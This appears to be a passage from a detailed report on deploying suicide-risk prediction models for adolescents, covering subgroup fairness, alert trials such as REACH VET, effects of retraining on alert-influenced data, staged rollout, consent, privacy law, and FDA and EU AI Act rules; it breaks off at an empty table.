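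The four-fifths rule is a poor test when base rates differ. A perfect model would flag exactly those patients who go on to attempt suicide. Among Tsui and colleagues' patients, it would flag 0.37% of White and 0.55% of Black adolescents, and fail the test because the ratio, 0.67, is below 0.8. A bad model can pass by flagging equal shares of each group. The one model in Josselyn and colleagues' study that flagged nearly equal shares flagged about 15% of all visits, and only about 1% of its alerts were correct.

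### Groups that the comparisons leave out

Researchers cannot test a model separately for sexual and gender minorities if the records do not identify them. Shortreed and colleagues had data only on sex assigned at birth, although the health systems they studied have begun to record gender identity and sexual orientation. These new fields may still be blank for teenagers who have not told their doctor. A hospital could ask a sample of patients about their identity and orientation in confidence, as Carson and colleagues asked about suicide attempts, and compare how well the model performs for each group.

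The first problem in checking a model for patients with disabilities is that the outcome labels can be wrong. In Edgcomb and colleagues' study, codes and chief complaints were poor at identifying suicide-related emergencies among patients with autism or intellectual disability. The Tsui, Shortreed and Josselyn studies compared patients by race and sex, but not by disability.

They did not compare patients by insurance type either, although insurance affects which clinics a family can use and how much a record contains. Haroz and colleagues' study of American Indian adults gives indirect evidence. Patients with private insurance made 84% of the visits in the primary care model's original validation. In Haroz and colleagues' study, 11% of patients had private insurance and 56% had Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, but the model still had an AUC of 0.81. This shows that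 the model can work in a mostly low-income population, but not that it works equally well for insured and uninsured teenagers at the same hospital.

### Leaving race out of the model

Some developers omit race from the model's inputs, as in the emergency department study that compared screening with a model. The model then cannot lower a patient's score because of race alone. But it still learns from records in which some patients' conditions were never diagnosed, and other data, such as insurance type, may partly indicate race.

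Whether leaving race out of the model helps depends on why recorded suicide rates differ between groups. If Black patients' suicide rate really is much lower, a model without race will probably overestimate their risk, which raises its sensitivity for them but lowers its positive predictive value. If the recorded rate is lower mainly because officials misclassify deaths, the model without race may estimate their risk more accurately than one that includes it. A hospital can fit the model with and without race and compare calibration and missed patients in each group, but it needs reliable outcome labels to know which version is better.

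### Using a different threshold for each group

Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalize sensitivity without changing the model. In the example, this required about 35,000 extra alerts for group B patients whose true risk was 0.25%, while the clinic did not flag group A patients with the same risk. That may be acceptable if the response is a helpful phone call, but it is hard to justify if an alert can lead to an unwanted intervention.

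The case for adjustment is stronger when the model underestimates one group's risk. If 3% of patients in a group attempt suicide but the model predicts 1.5%, the clinic can correct their predicted risks and keep the same threshold for everyone. Estimating the error requires enough attempts in the group, so the correction is least reliable for the smallest groups.

### Giving small groups more influence

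Another approach is to change the training data. In *Resampling to address inequities in predictive modeling of suicide deaths*, Reeves, Bhat and Goldman-Mellor (2022) used emergency department records to compare three ways of doing this. One resampled patients without regard to race, another trained a separate model for each racial or ethnic group, and the third, called "Equity," balanced the training data by both group and outcome.

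Balancing the training data by outcome within each group removes the difference in base rates between groups. This makes it easier to get similar sensitivities at a shared threshold. But a clinic that wanted to show doctors the predicted risks would have to recalibrate them, which could bring back the differences in sensitivity.

Afrose, Kazanis and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression*, keep the real outcome rates. Their model gives each group its own adjustment to a shared set of weights. For a person with facts $x$ in group $k$, the log odds are

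$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = x \cdot (\beta + \delta_k)$$

where $\beta$ contains the weights for the largest group and $\delta_k$ the adjustments for group $k$. An elastic net penalty keeps an adjustment near zero unless the data support it. The fitting procedure also weights people so that every group has the same total influence. If one group has 10,000 people and another has 1,000, each person in the larger group counts one-tenth as much. (The full method also adjusts for how the survey sampled people.)

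The researchers tested the method on survey answers from 452,344 US adults, after removing everyone under 18. The outcome was having thought about, planned or attempted suicide in the past year, and the predictors included distress during the same year, so the model detected existing problems rather than predicting future attempts. The method raised the AUC for Hispanic adults by 0.33 compared with separate models for each group. It also found more of the people with suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts in all five insurance categories, including Medicaid.

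The gain of 0.33 in AUC is suspiciously large. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the separate model for Hispanic adults must have had an AUC of 0.67 or less. But one of its predictors, serious psychological distress in the past year, was present in 74% of all adults with the outcome and 13% of those without it, which gives an AUC of about 0.81 for that predictor alone. Unless distress predicts the outcome very differently in Hispanic adults, the separate model did worse than this one predictor would have. The gain therefore probably reflects a faulty baseline more than an improvement from the new method.

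Afrose and colleagues also measured inequality by dividing the best group's result by the worst group's. This ratio falls when the worst group improves, but also when the best group gets worse, so a hospital should look at each group's result. The method might still suit adolescents, because a model for a small group can reuse most of the weights learned from everyone else. Researchers would first have to test it on adolescents' records, with future suicide attempts as the outcome.

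### Improving the labels

More accurate labels can help with both training and testing. Edgcomb and colleagues narrowed the gap in AUC between demographic groups by using more of the record than just codes and chief complaints. They were detecting emergencies that had already happened, but a prediction model could use the improved labels as its outcome.

The same approach may improve records of deaths. The review *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes a study that used software to analyze written accounts of violent deaths in 37 states. Training the software on accounts of Black people's deaths made it better at identifying suicides among them.

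A hospital can start by reviewing a sample of charts from each group to see how many documented attempts the codes miss. If the codes miss 20% in one group and 50% in another, a model that detects the same share of coded attempts in both groups could still detect different shares of the real attempts. Even after a chart review, a group that avoids or cannot reach care may look safer than it is.

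## Finding out what happens after an alert

A model can rank patients accurately in every group and still prevent no suicide attempts. Someone has to see the alert, act on it and offer care. The patient then has to accept the care, and the care has to work. The share of attempts that an alert system prevents is roughly

$$\text{sensitivity} \times \text{alerts acted on} \times \text{patients who then receive care} \times \text{attempts the care prevents}$$

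with each term written as a share. In *Predicting suicide attempts and suicide deaths among adolescents following outpatient visits*, Penfold and colleagues' model flagged 26.5% of the mental health visits that preceded an attempt when it flagged the top 5%. Suppose clinicians act on half of the alerts, 80% of those patients receive safety planning and follow-up calls, and this care prevents 17% of attempts, as Ross and colleagues assumed for adults. The system would then prevent about 1.8% of attempts. If clinicians acted on every alert, the benefit would double, just as it would if the model's sensitivity doubled. It would be smaller if some of these patients would have received the same care anyway.

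No published trial appears to have measured whether alerts from a model based on health records reduce suicide attempts by adolescents. Most of the evidence from models in use comes from adults, and all of it concerns suicide risk rather than PTSD.

### Whether clinicians act on alerts

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of showing an alert in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The clinics did not screen every patient for suicide risk. When a patient checked in, the model estimated the risk of an attempt within 30 days. The estimated risk reached the 2% threshold at 596 of 7,732 visits. The 561 patients who made these visits had a mean age of 59.

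The hospital's software randomly assigned each of the 596 visits to one of two alert designs. One interrupted the clinician with a pop-up window and showed an icon in the patient's summary panel. The other showed only the icon.

| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contain a risk assessment after that choice | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

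A year earlier, with no alerts, the notes contained a risk assessment for 8% of visits by patients with similar scores. The icon alone therefore seems to have had no effect. The same clinicians could receive both designs, so some may have learned to respond only to the pop-up. Even with the pop-up, clinicians chose not to assess more than half of the patients, and they documented only about half of the assessments they chose to make.

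Walsh and colleagues found no record of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or psychiatric admissions in the 30 days after any of these visits. The trial was too small to measure an effect on attempts, but the model probably overstated these patients' risk many times over. Its predicted risks averaged about 3.4%, which implies roughly 20 attempts after 596 visits. Some patients may have gone to another hospital after an attempt, but that is unlikely to explain a gap that large. In the model's earlier test on live records, there was one attempt for every 373 White patients with the highest scores. At that rate, fewer than 2 attempts would follow 596 visits.

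A passive flag also had little effect at Kaiser Permanente Washington. *Implementation of Suicide Risk Estimation Analytics to Support Mental Health Care* (Richards, Yarborough and colleagues, 2022) studied 4,789 mental health visits there by patients aged 13 and over. The clinic already gave patients the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, and clinicians used the Columbia scale to assess those who reported frequent thoughts of self-harm. A new flag on the clinic's schedule prompted clinicians to assess anyone with a predicted 90-day risk of at least 3%, regardless of their PHQ-9 answers.

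The flag appeared at 161 visits, 19 of them by 13- to 17-year-olds. At 57 of the 161 visits, the patient had reported frequent thoughts of self-harm, so the old rule already required an assessment, and clinicians completed it at 54. The flag could prompt additional assessments only at the other 104 visits, where patients had reported few or no such thoughts or had not answered. Clinicians completed the assessment at just 11 of these. Richards and colleagues gave no separate results for teenagers and did not measure later suicide attempts.

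The lesson about pop-ups probably carries over to pediatric clinics, since it concerns how busy clinicians use their screens. The exact response rates may not carry over, because a neurologist who rarely discusses suicide may respond differently from a child psychiatrist who asks every patient about it.

### How many alerts a health system has to handle

Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, calculated how many alerts Kaiser Permanente Northern California would receive. They applied a slightly modified version of Simon and colleagues' all-ages model to 1.4 million mental health visits in one year. The 254,779 patients had a mean age of 41. The modified model's AUC was 0.82, close to the original's 0.85.

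| Threshold | Median alerts per weekday |
|---|---|
| Top 5% | 162 |
| Top 1% | 14 |
| Top 0.5% | 4 |

If each alert took 20 minutes, a figure made up for illustration, alerts for the top 5% would take clinicians 54 hours a day across the region. When Kline-Simon and colleagues counted only each patient's first visit in the study period, the median number of daily alerts fell from 162 to 2, so nearly all the alerts came at return visits. A clinic could reduce the load by silencing repeat alerts for a few weeks after an assessment, unless the patient's score rises sharply.

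### The veterans' program

REACH VET, a program of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), is the largest test of what happens after an alert. Every month, software identifies the 0.1% of patients at each VA facility with the highest predicted risk. A coordinator notifies a clinician who knows the patient. The clinician reviews the patient's care, contacts the patient and considers changes such as a safety plan or closer follow-up. The program has identified more than 130,000 veterans since 2017, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

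The VA counted how often staff completed each step. The figures below come from McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*.

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the alert | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Clinician acknowledged it | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician reviewed the patient's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Clinician tried to contact the patient | 43% | 86% | 99% |
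| Contact attempts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |

Staff reached about 32% of flagged veterans in March 2017 and 88% in September 2021 (the product of the last two rows). The algorithm did not change, so the improvement came from staff and procedures.

Recent suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions raise the score, so patients tend to enter the top 0.1% just after a crisis, when most would improve anyway. Because of this regression to the mean, comparing veterans before and after an alert is not enough to show whether the program helped. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) addressed this by applying the algorithm to records from 2014 and 2015, before the program existed. They also used patients just below the threshold to adjust for other changes over time. They studied 173,313 veterans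 with a mean age of 51, 93% of them men.

The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of veterans with a documented suicide attempt, from the six months before identification to the six months after.

| | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| During the program | −10 | −4 | −6 |

There was a drop of 10 points with the program, but 7 of those points appeared even without it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the program's effect. Subtracting −4 from −6 leaves a reduction of 2 points. After adjusting for age and sex, McCarthy and colleagues reported a reduction of 5 points. The groups differed little in age and sex, so it is surprising that adjustment changed the result this much, and 2 points is the safer estimate.

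The evidence for fewer attempts is encouraging but weaker than evidence from a randomized trial. Attempt rates in the groups were already trending slightly differently before identification, which could account for some of the effect. But staff may have discovered more attempts among the veterans they were watching closely, which would hide some of the benefit. The study also counted every flagged veteran, including the many whom staff did not reach in the first years.

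The program has not been shown to affect deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group, also with a mean age of 51. Over 24 months, the suicide rate among flagged veterans was 0.92 times the rate expected from the comparison groups (95% confidence interval, 0.68 to 1.24). The program could therefore have cut suicides among these veterans by about a third or had no benefit. Dent and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10% difference over 12 months would require about 1.4 million patients.

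None of these estimates applies directly to adolescents. Most of the veterans were middle-aged men, and the VA had coordinators at every facility and could see what care patients received across a national system. A children's hospital can copy the way the VA tracks each step, but it should not assume the same reduction in attempts.

### Trials that could settle the question

*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in three US health systems designed to measure suicide attempts. The planned sample was more than 50 mental health clinics and about 395,000 patients. In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic eventually gets the intervention, but the clinics start in random order, and those that have not started yet serve as the comparison group.

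The planned sample size may still be too small. The trial is designed to detect an absolute difference of 1.5 percentage points, but the protocol's expected rate of attempts is only 0.6% of visits, so the rate could not fall that far. If the target applies to flagged patients, whose rate was about 6% in Northern California, the care would have to prevent about a quarter of their attempts to produce a difference that large. A result that is not statistically significant would not rule out a smaller benefit.

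The trial will not resolve the question for teenagers because its minimum age is 18, according to Tundra Space's *Evaluating Effectiveness and Implementation of a Risk Model for Suicide Prevention*, a copy of the registry entry. The entry lists a completion date of January 2026, and no results appear to have been published.

The closest evidence for young people is about the care that could follow an alert. In *Stratified Stepped-Care for Reducing Suicide Attempts and Self-Harm in Youth*, Asarnow, Clarke and colleagues (2026) randomized 301 people aged 12 to 24 who had recent suicidal behavior or thoughts, or a history of self-harm with depression. Everyone was in a health system that was improving its screening and access to treatment. Half were also offered therapy whose intensity depended on their level of risk.

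Over 12 months, 8.1% of those offered the therapy attempted suicide, compared with 9.6% of the others. The difference was not significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size, which would take roughly 5,700 people in each group. Total self-harm, which includes nonsuicidal self-injury, was 54% lower with the therapy. This suggests that a clinic could offer something useful after an alert. But the participants had known problems, and the therapy might help teenagers less if only a model had identified them.

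Other pediatric projects are at an earlier stage. BiotechHunter's *Stepped Approach to Reducing Risk of Suicide in Primary Care* lists a trial with 2,572 participants that is due to finish in July 2027. The trial tests a clinical pathway for young people at risk, not a model built from health records. FindATrial's *Improving suicide prevention for adolescents in primary care settings* describes a Pittsburgh project's plans to build a model from health records and run a randomized trial.

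### What alerts can cost patients and clinics

Clinicians who receive too many alerts start to dismiss them, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents* reports that none of the adolescent studies it reviewed examined how many alerts staff could handle. It suggests limiting alerts to a number the clinic can sustain, as hospitals already do for sepsis warnings. With a limit, clinicians are less likely to dismiss alerts, but the model misses more patients.

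The opposite danger is that clinicians take the absence of an alert as a sign of safety. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that the VA's model missed 98.1% of suicide deaths, mainly because it flags so few patients. The top 5% threshold in Penfold and colleagues' study would miss about three-quarters of the adolescent visits that precede an attempt. If clinicians skip the usual questions because no alert appeared, the harm could outweigh the model's benefit.

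False alerts can also lead to emergency referrals or admissions that a teenager does not need. At the top 5% threshold, the model would raise 454 false alerts per 10,000 visits. If 2% of these led to an emergency referral (an invented figure), the clinic would make 9 unnecessary referrals for every 36 correct alerts. The patients Richards and colleagues interviewed feared that an alert could lead to care against their will. In REACH VET, psychiatric admissions and emergency visits fell slightly more than expected, which is some evidence against this fear. But flagged veterans were often already in hospital, so the finding is weak evidence about a 14-year-old with no psychiatric history.

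Pediatric clinicians have similar worries. *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers* (Dayal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 clinicians and interviewed 8 clinicians, 9 patients aged 8 to 25 and one caregiver. Most of them welcomed a risk model in principle. Clinicians worried about coercive care, confidentiality, liability and extra demand for services, while patients and the caregiver warned that a badly handled alert could discourage young people from seeking care. The researchers excluded teenagers from an earlier study who had reported suicidal thoughts, so the interviews leave out some of the people most likely to be flagged.

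An alert can affect a patient's care long after the visit. If staff document it, later clinicians may see a "high suicide risk" label without knowing that an assessment found nothing, and some may take the patient's physical complaints less seriously. The alert can also influence the model's later predictions if its predictors include safety plans or referrals that followed the alert. A clinic can reduce these risks by recording the assessment result next to the alert and giving the alert an expiry date.

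Follow-up care is limited too. A clinic with 1,000 adolescent mental health visits a month would get about 49 alerts at the top 5% threshold. If it has 20 new therapy places, it cannot offer one to every flagged patient, and giving a place to someone after a false alert may delay treatment for a teenager who asked for help. Alerts that aren't followed by care take clinicians' time and can frighten families without making anyone safer.

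### How successful care corrupts later data

When care prevents an attempt that an alert predicted, the alert counts as a false positive. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flagged patients would attempt suicide without extra care, and the care prevents 20 of those attempts. The measured positive predictive value falls from 5% to 3%, although the model is as accurate as before. A hospital that looked only at this figure might switch off a system that was working.

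Retraining the model on such data can undo the benefit. In a hypothetical example, a clinic has two groups of 1,000 teenagers and can offer extra care to only one group at a time. The care prevents 60% of attempts.

| | Attempts in group A | Attempts in group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| First year, alerts for group A | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Second year, alerts for group B after retraining | 50 | 12 | 62 |

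After the first year, group A looks safer than group B, so the retrained model moves the alerts to group B, and group A loses the care that had kept its rate low. If care prevented only 17% of attempts, group A would still have 41 or 42 attempts, more than group B. The retrained model would then rank the groups correctly but underestimate group A's risk without care.

Alerts can also increase the number of recorded attempts, because clinicians who question flagged patients more closely find and code attempts they would otherwise have missed. The model then looks more accurate, and a retrained version may overestimate the risk for the kinds of patients the original model flagged.

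The problem could affect the VA's updated model, in use since June 2025. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that developers trained the model on veterans observed between 2016 and 2019. REACH VET began in 2017, so some of the highest-risk patients in the training data had received extra care because of the old model. The distortion may be small, because the program flags few patients and has no demonstrated effect on suicide deaths, but it would be larger for a program that prevented many attempts.

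A hospital should keep a dated log of every score, alert and response, and save the data from before the alerts began. It can also compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who have nearly the same predicted risk but do not trigger an alert. This requires enough patients near the threshold, which a single clinic may not have. Adding the extra care as a predictor does not correct for its effect on outcomes. Clinicians give the most care to the patients who worry them most, so the model could associate more care with higher risk.

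### Introducing a model in stages

A hospital can first run the model silently to check whether the data arrive in time, how many alerts the model would send, and whether predicted risks match observed rates among the hospital's own adolescents. Vanderbilt ran its model silently before the trial, yet the predicted risks appear to have been far too high in the neurology clinics. Each type of clinic therefore needs its own calibration check. The silent run also provides data that no alert has influenced, which the hospital will need for any later retraining.

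Next, the hospital recalibrates the model and decides what staff will do at each level of risk. The table shows one possible plan for 10,000 adolescent mental health visits, using the rates from Penfold and colleagues' data.

| Score | Visits | Followed by an attempt | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 101 | 12 (12%) | Pop-up, full assessment at the visit, follow-up call within a week |
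| Next 4% | 389 | 24 (6%) | Prompt to ask the Columbia scale questions |
| All others | 9,510 | 100 (1%) | Usual screening |

Under this plan, a score alone never leads to an emergency referral or admission; that decision depends on what the clinician finds. In the trial protocol from Stumbo and colleagues, the alert also prompts an assessment, and the clinician decides what happens next. A low score must not cancel the usual questions or override a clinician's concern, because most of the attempts in the table follow visits in the bottom row.

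Clinicians should see the pop-up only for patients in the highest-risk group. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* recommends matching the amount of interruption to the urgency of the problem. It also found that administrators called an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, while clinicians wanted it to change care and improve outcomes. A hospital should decide which of these it wants to achieve before launching the model.

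If the hospital has several clinics, it can randomly choose which ones start using the alerts first. This takes little extra effort and gives the hospital a fair comparison group, which it will not have if every clinic starts on the same day.

Once the alerts are in use, staff should count how many lead to an assessment, how many patients then receive care and how long they wait. They should also review every known attempt or death by a patient the model did not flag. Hospitals need death records as well as their own reports for this, because site reports in the VA identify only about one in three suicides among patients, according to McCarthy. *Characterizing veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high suicide risk* examines the diagnoses, social circumstances and use of services of veterans who died by suicide, including those with low predicted risk. A children's hospital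 would probably have to pool its cases with other hospitals to do the same.

Before launch, the hospital also needs to write rules for when to switch the model off. Attempts are too rare to be the only trigger. If 20 patients attempt suicide in a year and the model's true sensitivity is 26%, it could easily flag anywhere from 2 to 9 of them by chance. Faster signals include a broken data feed, more alerts than staff can answer, predicted risks that are twice the observed rates, or a rise in emergency referrals where the assessment finds no acute risk. An independent group should have the authority to act on these signals, much like the safety board in the three-system trial. That board meets twice a year to review quarterly attempt counts and can end the trial early. If the hospital switches the model off, it has to tell clinicians the same day, or they may take the lack of alerts as a sign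 that their patients are doing well.

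## Settling consent, privacy and legal duties

Before a hospital scores its teenage patients for risk, even silently, it has to decide whose permission it needs and who may see the scores. Parents usually consent to a minor's care and can usually read the record. But some teenagers hide suicidal thoughts from their parents, and some are in danger at home.

### Who agrees to scoring and tracking

Auerbach and colleagues obtained written assent from each participant aged 13 to 17 and written consent from a parent. Assent is a minor's own agreement, which does not replace a parent's consent but gives the minor a chance to refuse. Participants aged 18 consented for themselves. A clinic could use the same procedure for a location app, since someone already has to install the app and turn on location access.

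A hospital can run a model on existing health records without patients noticing. The main US health privacy law, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), lets hospitals use records to treat patients and run their own services without asking permission. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, require each hospital to have a written policy on which care needs informed consent and when someone else may consent for the patient. A hospital therefore has to decide whether its policy should cover risk scoring.

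If the hospital required a parent's consent for every score, it would miss teenagers whose parents deny the problem or are causing it. If a score only prompts a conversation, a reasonable compromise is to tell families about it and let them opt out, while still asking every patient the usual screening questions. A location app needs active agreement because it collects new data about a teenager's whole day. The teenager should also be able to stop the tracking without losing care.

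The age at which minors can consent alone varies by jurisdiction. Many US states let minors consent to some outpatient mental health care, for example from age 13 in Washington and 14 in Pennsylvania. In England, a child under 16 can consent to treatment if they understand well enough what it involves, a test called Gillick competence. Under *Self Harm and Suicidal Behaviour*, a safeguarding procedure used in Cumberland, hospital staff should consider both this test and parental consent after self-harm.

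### What patients and parents think of scoring

Dayal and colleagues read their interviewees a story in which a model flags an adolescent as high-risk, without the adolescent's knowledge, at an appointment about something else. The patients and the caregiver considered explicit consent essential. Some doubted that current law would stop companies from buying the data, while others would accept the model if clinicians assured them that privacy law covered it. One said that a doctor who spent a visit for a twisted ankle asking about depression would seem not to be listening.

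These are adults' views, although the paper gives the patients' ages as 8 to 25. The nine patients had a mean age of 22.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8. In a group of nine, nobody can be further from the mean than

$$0.8 \times \frac{9-1}{\sqrt{9}} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

so all of them must have been at least 20.

*Adolescent, Parent and Provider Perceptions of a Predictive Algorithm* involved people more like the families a pediatric clinic would ask for consent. Researchers interviewed 9 adolescents, 12 parents and 10 clinicians in two health systems before a model was introduced in primary care. According to Dayal and colleagues, participants in that study also worried about data safety. The study's recommendations include separate explanations for patients and parents, and short talking points for clinicians. Both studies are too small to show how many families would refuse.

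### Whether parents see the score

Under the HIPAA Privacy Rule, parents can generally see a minor's record. The main exceptions are care the minor could legally consent to alone, care a court authorized, and care the parent agreed to keep confidential. In those cases, access often depends on state law. A hospital can also refuse access if it reasonably believes the parent has abused or neglected the minor or could endanger them.

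A score in the record could therefore reach parents through an online patient portal before anyone has spoken to the teenager. A frightened parent might confront the teenager, and a hostile one might punish them or stop their treatment. The explanation for the score can also harm the teenager by revealing something they have kept private, such as their sexual orientation. Of the 83 participants in Auerbach and colleagues' study who had data on sexual orientation and gender identity, 44 belonged to a sexual or gender minority.

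Disability can make confidentiality harder to protect. A clinician in Dayal and colleagues' study said that some patients who depend on relatives for bathing and dressing do not want those relatives to also know about their suicide risk.

*Self-harm* (2022), a guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), recommends a safer order of steps. Staff should ask about abuse, violence and exploitation as early as possible, with the patient alone when appropriate. They should also seek the patient's consent early on to involve the family. If the patient refuses, relatives can still give staff information. The Joint Commission requires hospitals to look for possible victims of abuse when patients arrive and throughout their care. After an alert, a clinician can therefore speak to the teenager alone, ask whether home is safe and agree with them on what to tell the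 parents.

HIPAA allows a clinician to break confidentiality by disclosing information to a person who can help prevent a serious and imminent threat. A score alone rarely shows such a threat, since most of the highest-scoring visits in Penfold and colleagues' study were not followed by an attempt. But if a teenager describes a plan to attempt suicide tonight, the clinician has to involve someone who can keep the patient safe. If a parent is the danger, that person may be another relative or a child protection worker. Clinicians should explain these limits on confidentiality before asking about suicide. Another English version of *Self Harm and Suicidal Behaviour* warns staff against promising confidentiality they cannot keep.

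### What a location log reveals

A location log can still identify a teenager after the name is deleted. It usually shows the phone at its owner's home overnight and at school on weekdays, and few teenagers share both places with anyone except their siblings. Auerbach and colleagues had to locate each participant's home to calculate homestay, so the method depends on one of the most identifying facts in the log.

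Less precise data can identify people too. De Montjoye and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied hourly location records from 1.5 million mobile phone users, which were only as precise as the phone masts allowed. Four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the users.

A phone location log can show visits to a psychiatrist, a sexual health clinic, a place of worship or a partner's home. An abusive parent with access to the log could find a teenager who had gone to stay elsewhere. The log also reveals information about friends who never agreed to tracking.

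HIPAA's standard method for making records anonymous requires removing nearly all geographic detail below the level of a state and all dates more precise than a year. A location log without that information could not be used to calculate homestay. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, but this is hard to do for raw coordinates.

A safer design is to have the phone calculate the hours spent at home each day (homestay), send the clinic only that number and delete the coordinates. A leak would then reveal much less. The clinic could no longer use the coordinates to catch errors, such as a missed second home, so the family would have to enter each home when setting up the app.

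Legal protection in the United States depends on who holds the data. HIPAA covers most health care providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. If a hospital provides the app and a company runs it on the hospital's behalf, the law protects the location log much as it protects the hospital record. If a teenager downloads a similar app on their own, HIPAA usually does not apply, even if it records the same locations.

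Consumer law then provides some protection. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead users, and many health apps must notify users of data breaches. Some states go further. Washington, for example, requires consent before a company collects or shares health data beyond what it needs to provide the service. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection whether a hospital or an app company holds them.

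### Who responds at night

In Auerbach and colleagues' study, participants received questions in the app about suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts every Wednesday at 9 a.m. and had until 5 p.m. to answer, so worrying answers arrived during the working day. Clinical staff contacted anyone who reported frequent thoughts, a plan or an attempt, and connected them to emergency services if necessary. Staff did not respond to location data, which the researchers used only for analysis.

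A clinic could probably sustain the weekly survey. The 186 participants, each followed for six months, reported frequent suicidal thoughts or a plan on 97 surveys. At the same rate, 1,000 patients would generate about 20 calls every Wednesday. That number could rise to about 49 if patients answered every survey, since participants in the study answered 41%.

An alarm based on homestay would be much harder to staff. With a threshold of one standard deviation above each teenager's average, 1,000 patients would set off about 159 alerts a week, nearly all of them false. If the alarm ran continuously, alerts could come at any hour, but a clinic open from 9 to 5 on weekdays covers only 40 of the week's 168 hours. Keeping one person on duty at all times would take 4.2 full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and illness.

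A clinic can avoid most of this by calculating the score once a week, on a weekday morning. It would lose little, because Auerbach and colleagues linked time spent at home over a whole week to events in the following week, and nobody has shown that hourly changes in location predict danger in adolescents.

Families may still assume that someone is watching all the time. The app has to state clearly when staff read the data and give a number that works at night, such as 988, the US suicide and crisis line. One clinician in Dayal and colleagues' study feared becoming responsible for "people that aren't right in front of us" and wondered what would happen when staff could not reach them. A clinic needs a written procedure for this, including how often to call, whom to try next and when to involve emergency services. If an alert arrived at 2 a.m. and went unread until 9, the clinic's liability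 would depend on local law and on what it had promised.

The Joint Commission requires hospitals to decide who monitors and responds to their most important clinical alarms, and who may change or disable them. Those rules are a useful model for a suicide alert, even if it does not count as a clinical alarm.

### When the software counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and developers often need its authorization before selling a device. A 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions from this regulation, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. This guidance was last revised on January 29, 2026, and is not itself binding.

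To qualify for the exclusion, software must not analyze medical images or continuous signals. It must work from ordinary medical information about the patient, support a clinician's judgment without directing it, and let the clinician check the basis for its recommendation.

FDA has become more lenient about risk scores. Its graphic for the earlier version of the guidance listed risk scores and disease probabilities among the outputs that make software a medical device. Under the 2026 version, FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for some software that gives only one recommendation, provided it meets the other conditions. Examples include software that estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, and software that predicts future heart problems. FDA would still regulate a version that predicted heart problems within the next 24 hours.

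None of the examples concerns suicide, but Penfold and colleagues' 90-day model resembles the transplant example if a clinician sees its score before an appointment and has time to check it. The developer would have to explain the model in plain language, describe the training data and test results, and show when a patient's data are missing. These requirements are easier to meet for a regression with 29 predictors than for a forest with hundreds. Accepted medical sources should also support the relevance of each input, and that support would be hard to find for the urine cultures in Su and colleagues' model.

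Clinicians may prefer alerts for imminent risk, the kind that FDA regulates. In Dayal and colleagues' survey, 28 of 45 preferred them to alerts covering the next six months or year. FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a device because clinicians have too little time to check its reasoning and tend to rely on it too much (automation bias).

It is less clear whether FDA would treat location models as devices. It does not treat software as a device when it suggests follow-up options from a lung patient's average daily steps, and software that uses a weekly homestay figure could be similar. But software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily heart rate and other readings is a device, and a warning of a suicidal event next week is closer to that example. A model that diagnosed PTSD from a week of movements would probably be a device too. So would an app that advised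 teenagers or parents directly, although FDA does not enforce all its rules for some low-risk software of this kind.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Developers must manage risks, use suitable data, test accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also consider whether it could harm people under 18. Hospitals that use such a system must follow its instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it and keep its logs.

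A suicide or PTSD model sold for clinical decisions would probably be high-risk under the EU AI Act because it would be a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Software for triaging emergency patients is on a separate list of high-risk uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices. Developers still have to follow the EU's medical device and data protection laws in the meantime.

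The table gives the most likely position of four systems, based on these rules rather than on any official decision about a suicide model.

| System | FDA device rules | HIPAA | EU high-risk duties, if used there |
|---|---|---|---|
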